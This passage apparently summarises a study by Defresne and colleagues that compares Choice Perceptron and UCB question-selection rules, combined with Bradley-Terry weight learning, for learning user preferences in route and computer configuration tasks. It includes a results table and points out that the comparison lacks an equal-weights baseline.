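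The main competing method was Choice Perceptron, which shows the solution with the highest estimated value and a second that also has a high value but differs greatly from the first. Defresne and colleagues also introduced a way to learn the weights by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all answers so far. They tested every combination of selection rule and learning method, for 100 questions and 20 simulated users. The table shows how far the final solution fell short of the best, and how many questions it took to get within 10% of it.

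| Selection rule | Learning | Routes, shortfall | Routes, questions | Computers, shortfall | Computers, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice Perceptron | Original | 2.7% | 66 | 6.6% | 51 |
| UCB | Original | 1.1% | 29 | 7.7% | 67 |
| Choice Perceptron | New | 1.4% | 25 | 8.6% | 47 |
| UCB | New | 0.5% | 20 | 2.2% | 50 |

In the route task, the complete method needed 20 questions, while Choice Perceptron needed 66. The new way of learning alone would have cut this to 25, so adding UCB saved another five. In the computer task, UCB saved no questions, but combined with the new way of learning it led to a much better final choice. UCB's clearest advantage is speed. For routes with 20 stops, it picked a question in 0.004 seconds, while Choice Perceptron had to call a solver and took 52 seconds, which is longer than most people would wait between questions.

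Both rules used the same kind of answers, the same objectives to describe solutions and the same number of questions, but Choice Perceptron computed its own candidates while UCB used the prepared pool. In a test with 20 stops where both used the pool, the shortfall was 1.4% for the complete method and 2.9% for Choice Perceptron, though the two methods also learned differently.

Defresne and colleagues did not include random pairs or information gain in their comparison. They also left out a system that gives every objective equal weight and asks no questions. That omission is important because the simulated planners all wanted nearly the same thing. Their five weights were drawn from a distribution that puts each close to 0.20, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.04. Equal weights might therefore have done well, as the average user's preferences did in the test of Pep.
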